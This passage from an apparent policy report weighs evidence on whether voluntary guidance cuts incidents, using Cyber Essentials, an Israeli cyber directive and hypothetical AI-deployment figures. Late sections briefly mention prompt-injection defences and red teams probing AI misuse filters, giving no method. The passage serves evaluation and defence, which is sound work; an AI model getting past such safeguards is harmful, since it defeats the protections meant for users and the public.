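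Suppose 40% of firms offered help follow the guidance, compared with 10% of other firms, and 4.4% of the firms offered help have an incident in the next year, compared with 5% of the others. For every 1,000 firms it reaches, the offer prevents 6 incidents by persuading an extra 300 firms to follow the guidance, which is 20 incidents prevented per 1,000 firms persuaded. By the formula for uplift studies, a trial would need only about 30 firms in each group to detect the change in practice, but about 19,500 to detect the change in incidents. Trials can therefore test cheaply whether help changes what firms do, but using them to test whether it reduces harm would be very expensive.

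If everyone has to follow the guidance eventually, a staggered introduction can serve the same purpose. A bank supervisor could ask a third of its banks to start in January, a third in July and the rest a year later, and compare the banks that have started with those still waiting. The comparison only works if there are incident records from before the first start date, no start date was chosen because of a recent incident, no bank starts early, and the guidance takes effect within months. If banks needed two years to change their systems, the last group would start before the guidance had any effect on the first.

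Often an evaluator can't control who follows guidance or when, and has to make do with a before-and-after comparison with a control group. These invented figures are recorded incidents per 1,000 AI deployments:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that adopted the guidance | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Other organisations | 38 | 33 | −5 |

The rate among organisations that did not adopt the guidance fell by 5, presumably for some other reason, perhaps better models. The adopters' rate fell by 12, so the estimated effect of adopting the guidance is 12 − 5 = 7 fewer incidents per 1,000 deployments.

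The estimate is correct only if, without the guidance, the adopters' rate would also have fallen by 5, from 40 to 35. That assumption would be wrong if the adopters had hired more security staff in the same year. It would also be wrong if they had adopted the guidance after an unusually bad year, since their figures would probably have improved anyway. Evaluators can check whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though still unproven.

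The other organisations may also have used some of the guidance. If that accounts for 2 of their 5 fewer incidents, the true effect on adopters was 9 fewer incidents. In DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), for example, 13% of organisations that had never been certified had used the scheme's published guidance.

With 1,000 deployments in each group, the margin of error on the 7 would be about 23, so the result could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 7 would take about 11,000 deployments in each group.

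### When better detection hides success

Monitoring is part of much guidance, and it helps organisations find incidents they used to miss. Suppose an organisation has 80 incidents a year and detects half of them, so it records 40. After it follows the guidance, it has 60 incidents and detects 75%, so it records 45. Recorded incidents have risen by an eighth even though actual incidents have fallen by a quarter. Comparing adopters with a control group doesn't correct this error, because only the adopters have become better at detection.

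Something like this may be happening with Cyber Essentials. DSIT cites earlier research in which 50% of certified organisations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, against 24% of those never certified. One large organisation told the evaluators it now saw more incidents but fewer were getting through. However, certified organisations may be more attractive targets, and the survey answers can't separate the two explanations.

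Organisations can also use better detection as an excuse for any bad figure, so an evaluator should measure detection separately. The lending bank already does this by planting errors and counting how many its officers catch. If an organisation notices 75% of planted incidents and records 45 real ones, the true number is probably about 45 ÷ 0.75 = 60. This estimate works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to notice as real ones.

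Another option is to count something that doesn't depend on the organisation's own monitoring, such as insurance claims, though these also miss many incidents. Assured (2025), a trade publication, reports the UK government's finding that organisations with cyber insurance rarely claim even when they are eligible.

### What Cyber Essentials has achieved

The most quoted figure about Cyber Essentials appears in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an NCSC blog post by Anne W, which says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without a certificate. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, and the post doesn't explain the method. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that the cyber security minister declared the scheme was working based on this figure. An earlier figure of 80%, from 2022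 claims, at least compared organisations that had the same insurance policy.

Neither figure accounts for which firms choose to join the scheme. Suppose uncertified firms make 10 claims per 1,000 and certified firms make 0.8, which is 92% fewer. If the certified firms are careful enough that they would have made only 2 per 1,000 without the scheme, it prevented 1.2 claims per 1,000, not 9.2. Some firms may also forget they have free insurance, or not bother to claim on it because it covers only £25,000.

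The 2024 evaluation, which the research firm Pye Tait carried out for DSIT, states its limits much more openly. The evaluators considered both tracking organisations from before certification to afterwards and estimating what would have happened without the scheme. Instead, they surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, because a survey was quicker and the scheme had already run for years. They matched the groups only by size and nation. The certificate holders responded through a link that the certifying companies passed on, while the evaluators reached nearly all the others by phone, and only 6% of those contacted that way took part.

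The evaluators also didn't try to measure the change in successful attacks, because attacks can be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Instead they mostly asked people for their opinions, and 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their own security, so confidence is poor evidence of protection.

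The result least favourable to the scheme came from asking certificate holders how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without certification. The average ratings were between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, which, taken literally, means the scheme made little difference. DSIT suggests that people may overestimate what they would have done. This is plausible, since one large business said that without the scheme nobody would have been monitoring its 500 to 600 ageing machines.

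The NCSC gives one example with less self-selection. A wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get certified and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. The firms didn't choose the timing, but the NCSC mentions no control group. The company could have produced better evidence than all the claims data by starting with a random half of its partners.

Critics of Cyber Essentials can misuse figures too, such as the national total of cyber attacks. The Record pointed out that attacks were at record highs when ministers celebrated the scheme's tenth anniversary. But fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, so even a perfect scheme could hardly have lowered the total. Take-up has since grown to a record 61,430 certificates in a year, according to *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026).

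The Cyber Essentials controls did even better in a laboratory-style test. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, describes a study in which researchers picked 200 known software flaws at random and checked them against four imaginary firms. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected at least one firm. However, the researchers assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many don't, and real attackers don't pick flaws at random. The result is good evidence that the controls can work, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

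### The effect of a directive in Israel

The study that comes closest to linking government guidance with incidents is from Israel. The country's National Cyber Directorate issued more than 140 pages of guidance in June 2017. In an official survey that began three years later, firms had to say whether they knew of the guidance and had implemented it, which of 20 security controls they used, and whether they had handled an attack in the previous 12 months. Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew of the guidance in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*.

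Among firms of similar size and type, each extra security control went with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* about spurious results of this kind, which can arise because attractive targets buy more security and firms often buy it after an attack. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organisations over time, those that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to improve their use of the five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards.

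Gandal and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many controls a firm has but affects incidents only through those controls. Their variable was whether the firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance. They reasoned that firms that said so had probably added their controls before the year in question.

Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely than similar firms to have all six of what the study calls basic controls, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software. The published results imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. If the six controls explain that whole difference, then having all six lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 ÷ 15.4 = 0.38, or 38 points. For the riskiest firms, that chance would fall from 80% to 42%.

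The estimate depends on a big assumption. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only through the controls. But a vigilant firm probably does other useful things, and the calculation attributes their effect to the six controls. Some firms may also have implemented the guidance after an attack, which would bias the estimate in the other direction. Gandal and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too cautious.

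The estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.09 and a 95% interval from an 81-point fall to a 5-point rise. All the answers are self-reported, "incidents" include attempted attacks, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. The difference of about 6 points is more useful for judging guidance than the 38-point estimate, because it compares firms that had fully implemented the document with firms that hadn't. It is encouraging, but firms chose whether to implement the document, so other differences between them could explain the result.

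Other research doesn't settle the matter. The 2024 review covered 18 studies, including this one, and none was a randomised trial. Its most useful finding is that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. In one study of Microsoft accounts, asking for a second proof of identity at login cut break-ins by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, the same measure was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that organisations may have rolled it out inconsistently.

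### How far this carries over to AI

The cyber security evidence applies best where the task is to protect an AI system as ordinary software. An email assistant, for example, has accounts, permissions and updates like any other program, and there is no obvious reason why controls on them should work less well.

It carries over much less well to other AI risks. When a lending assistant recommends refusing creditworthy applicants, there is no attacker to keep out, and known defences against prompt injection are less reliable than a software update that fixes a flaw. Cyber Essentials also specifies five areas of technical control, while NIST's AI framework leaves the methods open. If how a company implements a control matters more than whether it adopts one, even for login checks, then a company's statement that it follows the NIST framework probably predicts very little about its incidents.

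Israeli firms had about two years to act on the directive before the period the survey covered. An AI deployer may change models several times in that time, so an evaluator would also struggle to tell the effect of guidance from the effect of a new model. A control group that uses the same models would help.

The studies of AI commitments and frameworks in the previous section didn't measure whether guidance reduced real-world harm. Neither did DSIT's survey on its code for company boards, whose stated aims don't include counting incidents. This work therefore can't show whether AI guidance works.

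Governments could start collecting better evidence now. Version 2.0 of NIST's framework is still a draft, so governments have time to record incident rates at a few hundred deployers before the final text appears. NIST could then offer a random half of them help following it. A trial that small couldn't show an effect on incidents, but it could show whether the framework changes what deployers do and whether the resulting safeguards pass tests.

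### Evidence about rare catastrophes

For the worst harms, even a perfect count of incidents would be nearly useless for judging guidance. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses an AI model to cause a catastrophe, and guidance halves it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 95% with the guidance and 90% without it, so ten such years would barely help to show whether the guidance had worked. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1%, and the models would change greatly in that time.

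Evaluators therefore have to look at earlier steps in the chain, starting with near-misses. A near-miss helps only if somebody acts on the warning. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, several people at NASA and its contractors knew that a seal could fail. Kroll and colleagues cite research on how conditions in the organisation obscured such concerns, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Each safe flight can make a known fault seem more acceptable. A fall in reported near-misses may mean that people have become safer or that they have stopped reporting them.

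Tests of safeguards give firmer evidence. A red team could attack a developer's misuse filter before and after the developer follows the guidance, using the same methods and effort both times. If the share of attacks that get through falls from 30% to 5%, the guidance probably improved the filter. But the test covers only attacks the testers thought of, and it doesn't measure how many real attackers there are or what they would do after the filter stopped them.

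Only expert judgement can fill the gap this leaves. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe with and without the guidance, working separately at first and writing down their reasons. At least some of them should have had no part in writing the guidance. It helps if they also forecast more frequent events, such as how soon somebody will bypass a new filter, because those forecasts can be checked within months. Forecasting these events well doesn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes, but an expert who is badly wrong about filters deserves less weight.

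Together, such evidence can give good reason to think that guidance makes a catastrophe less likely, though it can't show precisely how much less likely.

### Whether guidance can make things worse

Guidance can do harm if following it makes people feel safer than they are. Suppose guidance helps an organisation reduce its AI system's harmful errors from 5 to 4 per 1,000 uses. If managers are so reassured that they double the number of uses from 1,000 to 2,000, the total rises from 5 harmful errors to 8, even though each use is safer.

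Misplaced confidence in a machine's safety has killed people. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that caused several deaths and injuries in hospitals in the 1980s. Poor risk assessment and overconfidence in its design led people to ignore or discount incidents. With AI guidance, the greatest danger is compliance that exists only on paper, because the documents look like evidence that somebody has dealt with the risk.

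Guidance can also make people more worried. Certified organisations in the DSIT evaluation rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for those never certified. Worried organisations may be more likely to seek certification, so this doesn't prove that certification raised their concern, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if certification made them complacent.

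Customers may be more likely to be falsely reassured than the organisation itself. In the same evaluation, 61% of certificate holders said they were more likely to choose certified suppliers, although the basic certificate relies on a supplier's own answers to a questionnaire. A supplier that calls its AI "aligned with NIST" offers even less assurance, because nobody has to check the claim.

Guidance may also displace binding rules. A government that has published a voluntary code can say it has acted, and companies can point to the code when they argue that a law is unnecessary. The UK government, for example, chose to turn its AI security code into a standard instead of a law. If the government would otherwise have passed a good law, the code may have reduced safety overall.

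Nobody knows whether a law would reduce harm more than guidance does. The alternative to guidance is often no rule for years, and a voluntary text can become a step towards a binding one. Government contracts were the most common main reason for first joining Cyber Essentials, given by 35% of certificate holders. But *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* argues that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk, since so much depends on how organisations use them. It argues for practical support instead, such as the US-funded public catalogues of known software flaws, which help organisations decide what to fix first.

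That argument is weaker for frontier AI developers. A small firm may fail to follow guidance because it lacks staff or knowledge, and support can fix that. A catalogue doesn't help when a large developer skips a safety test to launch before a competitor. For such developers, a government could reduce the risk of displacement by announcing what would lead it to legislate when it publishes guidance. For example, it might promise a bill if independent testers could still get past the safeguards of more than a certain share of models after two years.
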